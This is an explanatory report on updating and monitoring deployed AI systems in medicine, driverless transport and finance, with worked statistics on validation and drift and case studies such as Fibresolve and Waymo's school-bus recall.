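Fibresolve, a test that analyses a CT scan and indicates whether a patient has idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), has been through the whole process. IPF is scarring of the lungs with no known cause, and doctors have to tell it apart from more than 200 other lung diseases. When scans are inconclusive, they may surgically remove a piece of lung, which carries a risk of death. The FDA authorised version 1 of Fibresolve in 2024, together with a PCCP.

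Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, describe the update. IMVARIA, the company that makes the test, is among their affiliations. They use older names for the parts of the plan, but the steps are easy to follow:

1. The permitted change was to add a second neural network that takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath) as well as the scan.
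2. The team trained this network on the patients it had used to develop version 1, of whom there were more than 2,000. The extra values were available for 63% of them. It then combined the new network's output with that of the old one.
3. It tested both versions on a locked set of 300 patients whom it had kept out of training. Surgical tissue supported the diagnosis in 95% of them.
4. Version 2 had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity, and the test had to rule out a loss of more than ten percentage points on either measure.

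If any of the three extra values is missing, the software falls back on version 1. This happened for 29 of the 300 patients.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with IPF whom the test identified, out of 83 | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Patients without IPF whom the test ruled out, out of 217 | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

Version 2 passed the test. Its sensitivity was 3.6 points higher, with a 95% interval from a loss of 1.2 to a gain of 9.1, which excludes a ten-point loss but does not establish an improvement. The versions disagreed about ten patients, and the totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine. The paper reports a p-value of 1.00, but that p-value appears to come from comparing how many patients each version flagged, which was 63 for both.

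Ten points is a generous margin for a test that finds 41% of cases. With a large enough sample, a new version could find almost a quarter fewer cases and still pass. Comparing every update with the version the FDA authorised at least prevents bio-creep.

Reusing data from the 300 patients saved a great deal of money, because each label had required a panel of specialists and usually an operation. But the source data date from 2005 to 2018, so the test cannot show how either version performs with today's scanners and patients. The same set had also supported the original authorisation, and each reuse makes it a slightly less reliable test.

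Neither version is good at finding early disease. Among patients whose lung function was still well preserved, both identified 11.8% of those with IPF.

### Why a plan does not permit free learning

Under Fibresolve's PCCP, its developers made one change listed in the plan, tested the result and locked the model again. The model did not keep learning from patients. To diagnose a different disease or let the model update itself every night, IMVARIA would need a plan that covered this or a new application.

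Even a plan that covered nightly learning would be hard to write, because the manufacturer would have to state in advance how to test versions that do not yet exist, and release each one only if it passed. For a disease that takes months to confirm, the diagnoses needed to test one version would arrive long after the next night's update. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, argue that such plans suit changes a manufacturer can foresee but do not resolve how to handle open-ended learning. One co-author works for Philips, which makes medical devices.

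The regulator approves a method in advance and need not see the results for each new version before release. Safety therefore depends heavily on the manufacturer running the tests honestly and on the tests being hard enough. A hospital can reasonably ask for the protocol and the results before it accepts an update.

### Few plans and few retrainings

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, looked for PCCPs among 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026) that 43 of them (5.4%) had one. The researchers thought manufacturers with differing levels of experience could manage the process, and wrote that the barriers to adoption remain unidentified.

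Uptake may be low partly because the FDA authorised many of these devices before it finalised the guidance. A manufacturer that doesn't intend to retrain its model also has little use for a plan.

Hospitals have only patchy public information about the plans. It included a list of modifications for 90% of plans, but an impact assessment for only 72%. For about three-quarters, it explained how the manufacturer would notify users. Among these, 70% relied on changes to the label or instructions, while in 30% the manufacturer promised to write to users directly. A small hospital could easily miss a changed instruction leaflet, so it should ask for direct notice in its contract.

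Retraining was already rare before these plans existed. In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) grouped 567 FDA approvals up to mid-2023 into 416 distinct devices. Manufacturers had reported updates to 101 of them. Only six devices were retrained on new data, while 55 gained a new prediction task. More may have been retrained, because manufacturers did not specify how they had changed the models in 22 devices, and changes that needed no new approval would not appear in the data. Still, the pattern suggests that manufacturers have stronger commercial reasons to add features than to keep an existing model accurate.

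The same researchers tested retraining on models that detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays from three American hospitals. When they retrained a model from one hospital on 5,000 images from another, its AUROC rose by 0.075 on average at the new hospital but fell by 0.176 at the original one.

This was simple retraining with no safeguard against forgetting, so the loss is probably larger than a careful developer would accept. But it shows why a single update for all customers can hurt some of them. Epic avoids this problem by fitting the model separately at each site, but every hospital then has its own version to validate.

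### Early recalls

Lee, Kramer and colleagues, in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices cleared by the FDA with its recall records in November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls. Seventy-nine recalls (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for all devices cleared through the same route.

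The 43% is a share of recalls, and only about 3% of the devices had a first recall within a year. The researchers counted each device and recall number pair separately, so a few devices with many recalls weigh heavily in the total. Recent devices could only have had early recalls, which also raises the share. Some recalls concerned physical or biochemical hazards, so the figures describe products that contain AI and don't isolate failures of the AI itself.

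Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and whether the device was cleared before 2020. This is decent evidence for testing before release, although unmeasured differences between the devices could explain some of the higher odds.

Recall records are much less useful for finding gradual decline. A review of 943 adverse events in the FDA's database, cited by Afdideh and colleagues, concluded that drift does not count as a reportable event. A model that misses two more patients in a hundred each year may never produce a report, because no single miss looks like a malfunction.

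### Two European routes

In Europe, a manufacturer's update can raise questions under two laws, the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation. Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a change does not require a new assessment if the manufacturer described it in the technical documentation at the first assessment. The device regulation has no equivalent, so the same update may still count as significant and go back to a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices. Freyer and colleagues think this burden is one reason manufacturers often sell static models.

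In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding PCCPs to the device regulation.

| | AI Act, Article 43(4) | Proposed device reform |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | No new assessment under the AI Act for documented changes | No new device assessment for changes in an approved plan |
| Status | Adopted law, but high-risk duties for devices start in August 2028 | Still before the European Parliament in late August 2026 |
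| Main gap | Leaves the device regulation's own test in place | Covers only changes the manufacturer can anticipate |

The August 2028 date comes from the Digital Omnibus, an amending law the EU adopted in July 2026. The law also lets the Commission limit AI Act requirements where device law already protects patients equally well, and gives it until 2 August 2027 to set out those limits. For now, the AI Act's exemption has little practical effect on devices, and a manufacturer in Europe cannot use an American-style plan.

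Khan and Saeed (2026) explain in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that hospitals and other organisations can take on a provider's legal duties if they substantially modify its high-risk system. Those duties include risk management, technical documentation and logging, which would be a heavy load for the invented hospital's one analyst. Khan and Saeed also warn that a company building on someone else's language model may have no contractual right to the documents it needs, so it should make supplying them a condition of purchase.

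The proposed reform would make it easier for hospitals to share software they have built, so a small hospital could benefit from a larger one's work. It would also let hospitals keep using such software for ten years after a commercial equivalent appears. But Freyer and colleagues point out that the software could remain in routine use all that time without the outside assessment that commercial products undergo.

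### Do continuing duties protect patients or large firms?

CPI's *Beyond the Algorithm*, written by a health-care lawyer and an investment adviser, argues that duties lasting through a product's life concentrate the market among large companies. It cites industry estimates that a digital health start-up should budget $75,000 to $250,000 for basic regulatory and security costs, and more than $500,000 if it needs FDA clearance. A large company can spread these costs over many products and customers. Hospitals may then prefer the large company because they expect it to stay in good standing with regulators, even when a start-up has the better algorithm.

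The cost argument is plausible for the same reason that small hospitals pay more per patient for monitoring. The evidence that regulation is already concentrating the market is weaker. CPI cites large funding rounds, Epic's growing market share and the low use of predictive AI in independent hospitals, all of which could have other causes. Its cost figures also cover only getting to market, not the continuing duties that follow.

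People who favour lifecycle duties want to protect patients. A test at market entry cannot detect a fault that appears two years later, so Khan and Saeed want compliance to continue through monitoring and every modification. The link between missing validation and recalls supports testing before release, but it does not show that duties after release reduce harm. No study here compares patients under stricter and looser regimes.

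The recall figures complicate both positions. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, so a market dominated by large firms would not obviously be safer. However, large firms probably have more devices in use, which makes faults more likely to be found, and a company that recalls a product has at least noticed the problem.

Removing a duty from manufacturers would leave much of the work undone or pass it to hospitals. Stanford's audits took an average of 115 hours each. If 300 hospitals each spent that long checking an update that the vendor had not tested, they would spend 34,500 hours in total. It makes more sense for the vendor to run the common tests once and for each hospital to check what is specific to its own patients. Start-ups may need help with the cost, and CPI mentions that specialist firms could sell them compliance services. Exempting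 small manufacturers from testing would move the risk to patients, who cannot judge it.

### Clinics in Thailand and Kenya

In clinics with few doctors, AI could provide expertise that patients otherwise wait months for or never get. But these clinics often lack the equipment and technical staff the software needs.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, studied a Google system that looks for eye damage caused by diabetes. They observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand. The nurses had been photographing patients' eyes and sending the images to specialists, who took up to ten weeks to reply. The system was meant to give an answer during the visit.

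The system rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken, which helps the pupils widen enough for a good photograph. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere, which sometimes meant missing a day's work, even when a nurse could see nothing wrong. Slow internet connections added delays, and at one clinic a two-hour outage cut the number of patients screened that day from 200 to 100.

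The study was small and did not measure accuracy, but a later trial at nine Thai clinics did. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) reported that the system caught 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for specialists, with about the same specificity. The algorithm was evidently good enough, but the clinics also needed darker rooms, a reliable connection and a sensible rule for images the software could not grade.

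*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of a language-model tool at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. The tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reviews a clinician's notes and decisions during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a possible concern and red for a serious one. The clinician has to look at a red alert before continuing, but still makes the decision.

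The researchers compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the tool and others didn't. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. These are relative reductions, and the doctors judged errors from the clinicians' notes. Because the tool also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, it could make their care look somewhat better than it was. OpenAI staff took part in the study.

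Patients' own reports were less conclusive. In the group with the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better at follow-up, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could be due to chance. Penda and PATH, a global health organisation, set up a randomised trial to measure the tool's effect on patients directly.

Installing the tool was not enough to get these results. Penda tracked how often clinicians ignored red alerts, had colleagues coach those who did, and rewarded good use. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell from more than a third to about a fifth. Penda also already had electronic records and people who could connect the software to them, adjust its prompts and reduce unnecessary alerts. A rural clinic with paper records would need all of this before it could expect a similar benefit. Penda will also have to repeat part of the work whenever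 it replaces the underlying language model.

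## Transport: rare failures and software that changes across a fleet

At Penda Health, a clinician who sees a red alert can stop and think before deciding. A driverless car at 35 mph covers about 50 feet every second, and it often carries nobody who could take over. It also endangers people who never chose to use it. In January 2026, a driverless taxi run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, hit a girl who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The second figure comes from Waymo's own model, and even if it is right, the girl and her parents had no say in whether the car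 should be there.

Fatal failures are also so rare that a dangerous system can run for a long time without one. A software fault can endanger more people than a tired driver can, because a single update can put it into every vehicle in a fleet within days.

### How many miles would show that a car is safe

In 2016 two researchers at RAND, an American research institute, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, took as their benchmark the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013. The 3/n rule from the hospital's clean test notes applies here too, with miles in place of notes. To be 95% confident that the death rate is no higher than the benchmark, a developer needs n miles without a death:

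n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years to drive the required distance. Kalra (2016) points out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars would take six weeks. But that test would put 10,000 cars with unproven software on the road.

Human drivers would cause about three deaths over 275 million miles, so a system as safe as they are would fail the test 95% of the time. A system would have to be about 13 times safer than human drivers to have an 80% chance of passing. A single death raises the requirement to roughly 435 million miles.

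Injuries and crashes are more common, so they need fewer miles.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human benchmark, per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles to show the system is no worse, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show it is 20% better, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes mileage estimates of this kind for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This problem does not affect the 275 million miles, which come from an exact formula, and it hardly affects the 11 billion, which is based on about 99 expected deaths. It matters more for smaller samples. For a system with half the human injury rate, the approximate formula gives 16 million miles as enough to show that the system is safer. An exact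 calculation shows that a test of that length would show this only 58% of the time, and that about 27 million miles are needed.

### What evidence survives an update

Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week that autumn, according to NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. At that pace, driving 275 million miles takes more than two and a half years, and Waymo changes its software much more often. One release from August 2025, which turned out to have a serious fault, was in wide use for about eight weeks, or roughly 16 million miles. Even with no deaths, that mileage would be enough only to rule out a death rate above 18.7 per 100 million miles, 17 times the human benchmark.

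Discarding all the miles driven before an update would be odd, since most of the software presumably stayed the same. To count them, a developer needs a limit on how much worse the update could be. If engineers can defend the claim that it at most doubles the death rate, the old evidence still holds with a bound twice as high, and 550 million old miles count as much as 275 million new ones. However, nobody can measure this factor directly, and the bound fails if the update is bad enough to exceed it.

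Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would also need other methods, such as simulation and tests of particular scenarios. In simulation, they can replay recorded drives with the new software and compare its decisions with the old ones, which takes hours instead of months. This method assumes that simulated people behave like real ones, because once the new software brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the recording no longer shows what a cyclist behind it would have done.

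Scenario tests put the car through a fixed list of difficult situations, on a track or in a simulator. Like the hospital's file of past cases, the list is still useful after an update because the developer can run it again on every version, but it covers only situations that somebody thought of.

Injury and crash rates are measured on real roads, and at its 2025 pace Waymo would need two weeks to reach 3.9 million miles. Using these rates as evidence about deaths means assuming that deaths fall along with them. But a cautious car might have few minor collisions and still drive at speed into a closed construction zone. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports Waymo's claim of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That would be a large benefit if it holds up, but it is an average over many situations, so a new fault in one of them can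 go unnoticed.

Staged release works as a test only if the fault appears while few cars have the new version. Waymo's faulty release is an example of how this can fail.

### The school-bus recall

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 some of Waymo's cars stopped for school buses and then drove on too early. Waymo gave its account to the regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

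| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the software release with the fault |
| Mid-September | The release is in wide use |
| 22 September | First known failure |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | The fix reaches all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
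| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a second inquiry, into whether the fix worked |

The cars' software had long included a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed a different part of the software, the method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus it had stopped for, and the car moved off. A test of the old feature alone could have missed this error, and so could a scenario test that ended once the car had stopped.

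Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault between 25 September and 14 November, or about 1.7 a week across the fleet. If a tenth of the cars had run the new release for four weeks before the rest, those cars would have received about 0.7 citations on average, with about an even chance of none. If they had received one, someone would still have had to recognise it as a sign of a new fault.

Waymo's fix reached the whole fleet in 12 days. Waymo owns all the cars, so it did not have to persuade thousands of owners to visit a dealer. Every car already had the fix when Waymo filed the recall, and the fault had caused no collisions.

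But the violations continued. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 when it wrote the letter that NHTSA published, five of them after Waymo said on 5 November that updates were in place. By mid-January the count was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Allowing for holidays, that is 14 violations in the eleven or twelve school weeks before Waymo's statement and ten in about seven school weeks after it, so the rate did not fall. Some of the ten may have involved cars that did not yet have the fix, and Waymo may have been driving more in Austin by then.

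A complete fix would have been easy to detect. The district was recording 1.5 violations a week, and at that rate two school weeks without any would happen by chance only about one time in twenty. When failures are this frequent, engineers can check a repair soon after making it, which they can't do for deaths because deaths are much rarer.

At least one later violation had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives federal accident investigators' preliminary findings on a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car's software sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the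 bus. The wrong answer came from the person meant to catch the software's mistakes, so no repair to the August code would have been enough to prevent this violation.

Blad reports that Atlanta's schools have recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any happened before the August release, they must also have had another cause.

Waymo argues that its cars are still better than people around school buses. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes its safety chief, who praised the district for reducing human violations from more than 10,000 a year. Over 36 school weeks, 10,000 violations come to about 280 a week, against 1.5 for Waymo. At those rates, Waymo's cars did better than human drivers only if they made up more than about one in 190 of the cars that met a stopped school bus. The comparison means little without that share, and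 the drop in human violations raises the share Waymo would need.

In November 2026 NHTSA wrote that most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix was complete. This doesn't show that the rate rose, because the period after the fix is much longer than the period before it. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026 (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). If citations follow violations at all closely, this is good evidence that the cars eventually improved. A count of violations would be stronger evidence, since a car can pass a bus without getting a citation, as happened in the first known case. Most likely, the November fix removed one cause and Waymo took several more months to deal with the others.

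### When the repair is to stop driving there

Construction zones have been a harder problem. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 of its driving systems because the software might let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. NHTSA (2026) noted that no remedy was ready and that Waymo had narrowed its operations in the meantime. Waymo later resumed freeway rides. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic.

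California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It noted that the new incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere it offered them, but kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026).

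This fallback keeps most of the service running, because the cars can still use city streets, but it depends on the company knowing where the fault occurs. Restricting the cars to certain roads is easy when the fault is tied to freeways, but much harder when it appears only around school buses, which could be on any street. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads during the hours when school buses ran, but Waymo refused.

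### Approving updates on the road and in the air

In the United States, companies do not need federal approval to release new driving software. NHTSA acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls, and states can restrict permits, as California did. Many other countries require an authority to approve a vehicle type before sale, under rules written by a United Nations forum.

Two of these rules, both from 2020 and in force since January 2021, deal with software. UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to manage the risk of cyberattacks throughout a vehicle's life, which includes watching for new attacks after sale. UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates. Manufacturers must track which software their vehicles run, protect updates from tampering and check whether an update affects anything the authority approved. If an over-the-air update fails to install, the vehicle must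 return to its previous version or to a safe state. The EU has applied both regulations to all new cars since July 2024.

These rules govern how manufacturers handle updates, so a manufacturer could comply fully and still release software that drives past school buses. The forum's newer work comes closer to addressing that problem. On 24 June 2026 it adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 covers buses and lorries as well as cars, as the GlobalAutoRegs index of vehicle rules (2026) shows.

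A parallel text serves countries such as the United States that do not use UN approvals. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and to continue monitoring after deployment. They must also write a *safety case*, a documented argument, with evidence, that the driving system can operate safely. GlobalAutoRegs records the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explaining in March that the rules rely more on these elements than on fixed tests.

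A safety case seems the right approach for software that changes, because a developer can revise it with each release, whereas a fixed test covers only the software the car had when it was tested. Safety cases are also harder for the authorities, who have to judge an argument instead of checking a result. The guidance meant to help them was still a draft in the spring, with a revised version due in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Countries also have six months to object to a new UN Regulation, so No. 185 could not take effect before the last days of 2026. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

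Aviation is stricter about learning after deployment. A 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers only models that developers train in advance and freeze before approval, not models that keep learning in flight. An airline can therefore use a locked model, but retraining it counts as a change to the approved design. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

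Freezing the model would not have prevented the school-bus fault, however, because the fault came in a release that Waymo's engineers wrote and chose to install. It might have been caught if Waymo had been required to show an independent reviewer, before release, how the changed predictions affected every feature that used them. That requirement would delay releases, and it would have delayed the fix equally unless the rules let urgent repairs through faster.

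### A town with six driverless buses

If a town leased six driverless buses and ran each one 12 hours a day, 300 days a year, at an average of 12 mph, together they would cover about 260,000 miles a year. At that rate, the town would need 15 years without an injury to show that the buses cause no more injuries than ordinary traffic, and more than 1,000 years without a death to show the same for deaths. The town also could not inspect the software, so it would depend on the vendor and the authorities for evidence on the overall safety of each version.

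The town knows its own streets, so somebody there has to list the places where the buses could meet something unusual, such as the school gate at 8:30, the underpass that floods or next month's roadworks, and give the list to the vendor. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how Waymo recalled two generations of its system in May 2026 because cars on faster roads might slow down for deep water without stopping. A member of staff should also ride the routes after each material update. Riding four routes at three times of day would take about 12 hours, or 144 hours a year if updates come monthly.

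Such rides catch gross faults but miss rare ones. Austin's school district lent Waymo a parking lot, staff and seven school buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two cars, but two or three more violations followed, the district's representative told School Transportation News. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If they meet 2,000, then 1.7 citations a week means roughly one failure in 1,200 encounters. At that rate, two cars that each met a bus every five minutes for four hours would have 96 encounters and a 92% chance of showing no fault.

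Incident reporting should not rely only on drivers filling in a form. None of Austin's school bus drivers had reported the Waymo cars that illegally passed their buses. The district's police found the violations on video from the buses' stop-arm cameras, and they looked only because of news from Atlanta, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. A town with driverless buses should have somebody review a sample of video every week, including from days when nobody complained.

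Staff training has to cover the people who can overrule the software. The January incident in Austin gives the town reason to ask who responds to queries from the buses' software, what those people can see and how often they are wrong. The town's own dispatchers need to know how to stop a bus and when they may stop all six.

The fallback is the expensive part because a bad update can take a whole fleet of driverless buses out of service on the same morning. Ordinary buses break down one at a time, so a fleet of six can manage with one spare. If six driverless buses stop together, the town needs six replacement vehicles and six drivers, or a plan for which routes to drop. If it has let its drivers go, it has no adequate fallback.

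A regional airline cannot inspect its aircraft's software either, but it is in a better position. It has trained pilots on board and a duty to report safety incidents. An approved list also sets out which equipment an aircraft may fly without, and under what conditions, so the airline knows before departure whether a flight can go ahead with a system switched off. It still has to train its crews for each new software version and check that the version suits its own airports.

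The Waymo case offers only indirect evidence on whether small operators can do this work. Austin did much of it, but it is a large district with its own police and cameras already on its buses. A town with one transport manager may have neither. Even Austin could not make Waymo change its hours, because it had no contract with the company. A town that leases its buses does have a contract, which can include the right to suspend the service, notice of every update and access to the video.

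## Finance: opponents who adapt and outcomes that arrive late

Fraudsters study a bank's fraud detector and change their methods when a payment fails. Lenders have a different problem, because they learn that a loan was a mistake only when the borrower stops paying, and they never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

Both large and small firms face these problems. Banks of all sizes are exploring AI, and some use it to detect fraud as it happens or to decide who gets credit, according to regreport.info's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the US.

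### A detector that teaches its opponents

Suppose a bank blocks card payments above a secret limit, set below $1,000, when the merchant is unfamiliar. A fraudster with stolen card numbers tries $500. If the payment goes through, the next attempt is $750, and if it fails, $250. Each attempt halves the range, so seven attempts locate the limit to within $10. Real detectors combine many signals and are much harder to map, but every approval or refusal still reveals a little. Fraudsters test the live system every day, while the bank might pay for adversarial testing only twice a year.

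Fraudsters can also defeat a detector by committing more of the fraud it already tends to miss. In this invented example, a bank has two types of fraud, totaling 200 cases a month, and its model is good at catching only one type.

| Type of fraud | Share the model catches | Frauds a month at first | Frauds a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments with stolen card details | 90% | 160 | 40 |
| Payments that customers are tricked into making | 30% | 40 | 160 |
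| Both types | 78% at first, 42% later | 200 | 200 |

The model recognises each type as well as before, but it now misses 116 frauds a month instead of 44. This is concept drift. If 20,000 payments a month look like the second type, the share of these that are fraudulent has risen from 0.2% to 0.8%, and the model still assigns them the old probability.

A fall this large is easy to detect once the bank knows which payments were fraudulent. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall needs ten frauds. The bank in the example has ten in a day or two, but a small bank with five frauds a month needs two months. Both also have to wait for customers to notice and report the payments, which they may not do until they read their statements.

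How quickly the bank responds matters only relative to how often fraudsters change methods. If it takes four weeks to respond to each new method, its detector is out of date about 15% of the time when fraudsters change methods every 26 weeks, and half the time when they change every eight weeks. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* (2026) reports that the OCC thinks AI is making fraud quicker and attacks easier to carry out, but that banks can also use AI to defend themselves.

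Retraining only on recent fraud also leaves a model vulnerable to older methods. Fraudsters will go back to using stolen cards if the new model no longer detects this, whereas a hospital's old treatment patterns may never return. A fraud model therefore needs old cases in its training data for longer than a medical model might. Outsiders cannot easily tell how fast deployed fraud detectors get worse, because banks have little reason to publish results that fraudsters could use.

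### Loans that take a year to grade

A lender might count a loan as a default if the borrower falls three months behind within the first year. Suppose 4% of its loans default, and a change in the economy raises the rate to 6% without affecting the model's scores. With the same error rates as in the fraud example, the lender needs about 680 loans to detect this rise. It has to make those loans and then wait a year to learn the outcome of the last one.

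| | 100 loans a month | 1,000 loans a month |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 680 loans | 7 months | 3 weeks |
| Time until the last loan is a year old | 12 months | 12 months |
| Total wait | 19 months | Just under 13 months |
| Loans made during the wait | 1,900 | 12,700 |
| Additional defaults from those loans | 38 | 254 |

Ten times as many patients would shorten a hospital's wait for deterioration cases by 90%, but ten times as many borrowers would shorten a lender's wait by only a third, because making more loans doesn't bring any loan's first anniversary closer. A large lender therefore gets its answer a little earlier but makes far more bad loans in the meantime.

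Lenders can use an earlier sign of trouble than default, such as a missed payment in the first three months. This works as long as early missed payments predict default. If the government lets borrowers postpone payments during a recession, fewer will miss early payments even as their finances get worse.

### The applicants who leave no record

A bank that blocks a suspicious payment can ask the customer whether the payment was genuine, but it can't find out whether someone it refused a loan would have repaid it.

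Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank for loans. The bank earns $600 on each loan that is repaid and loses $6,000 on each default, so it approves applicants whose predicted risk of default is below 9%. Its model predicts a 5% risk for people with steady incomes and 20% for people with irregular incomes. A loan officer overrules the model and approves 40 people with irregular incomes because they have large savings, which the model does not use.

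| Income | Applicants | Loans made | Defaults the model predicted among them | Defaults the bank recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 600 | 600 | 30 | 30 |
| Irregular | 400 | 40 | 8 | 2 |

The bank's monitoring recorded 32 defaults where the model had predicted 38, so the model seems slightly too cautious, especially about people with irregular incomes. But the 40 of them who got loans were unusually safe, and the bank has no outcomes for the other 360, so this may not be true of the group as a whole.

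Retraining on data with this gap leads to bad loans. In the new training data, 2 of 40 borrowers with irregular incomes defaulted. That 5% rate is the same as for borrowers with steady incomes, so the retrained model approves everyone. The bank will need another year to find out whether the old estimate of 20% was right. If it was, the next 400 applicants with irregular incomes will produce 80 defaults. Compared with the old policy, the bank will make 360 more loans and have 78 more defaults, for a net loss of about $300,000.

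The error could also go the other way. Suppose the true risk for people with irregular incomes has fallen to 8%, so that 30 of the 360 rejected applicants would have defaulted. The bank should now approve them and would earn a small profit. But its records would still show 2 defaults among 40 loans, so the bank could not determine which situation it is in from any analysis of those records. If it keeps the old model, it will go on refusing people who would have repaid.

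Lenders try to fill the gap with *reject inference*, which estimates how rejected applicants would have behaved. They may look up whether those people got credit elsewhere and repaid it. This helps, but another lender's borrowers are also a selected group, and some applicants will have been refused everywhere.

The most direct solution is to lend to a few rejected applicants at random. If the bank lent to one in 20 of them, it would make 18 such loans for every 1,000 applicants. It would need about 46 loans for an 80% chance of telling the two situations apart. At 1,000 applicants a year, making those loans would take two and a half years, and the bank would learn the last borrower's outcome a year after that. If the old estimate was right, the experiment would cost the bank about $38,000, far less than the mistaken retraining. But about ten of the borrowers would default, which would harm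 them as well as the bank.

### When twenty banks buy the same model

If 20 banks each use their own fraud model, and each model independently has a 5% chance a year of a failure that costs $2 million, the banks' expected losses total $2 million a year. Five or more of the models would fail in the same year only about once in 390 years. If the banks all use one model with the same 5% chance of failure, their expected losses are still $2 million a year, but about once in 20 years the model would fail at all 20 banks and they would lose $40 million.

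Real models lie between these extremes, since banks that build their own may still use the same data and methods. A fraudster who finds a weakness in a shared model can exploit it at every bank that uses it, and an applicant it wrongly rejects may be unable to borrow anywhere. Trading models can also make one another's losses worse. If many funds use similar rules to decide when a market is too risky, they may all sell at once and push prices down further, which triggers more selling.

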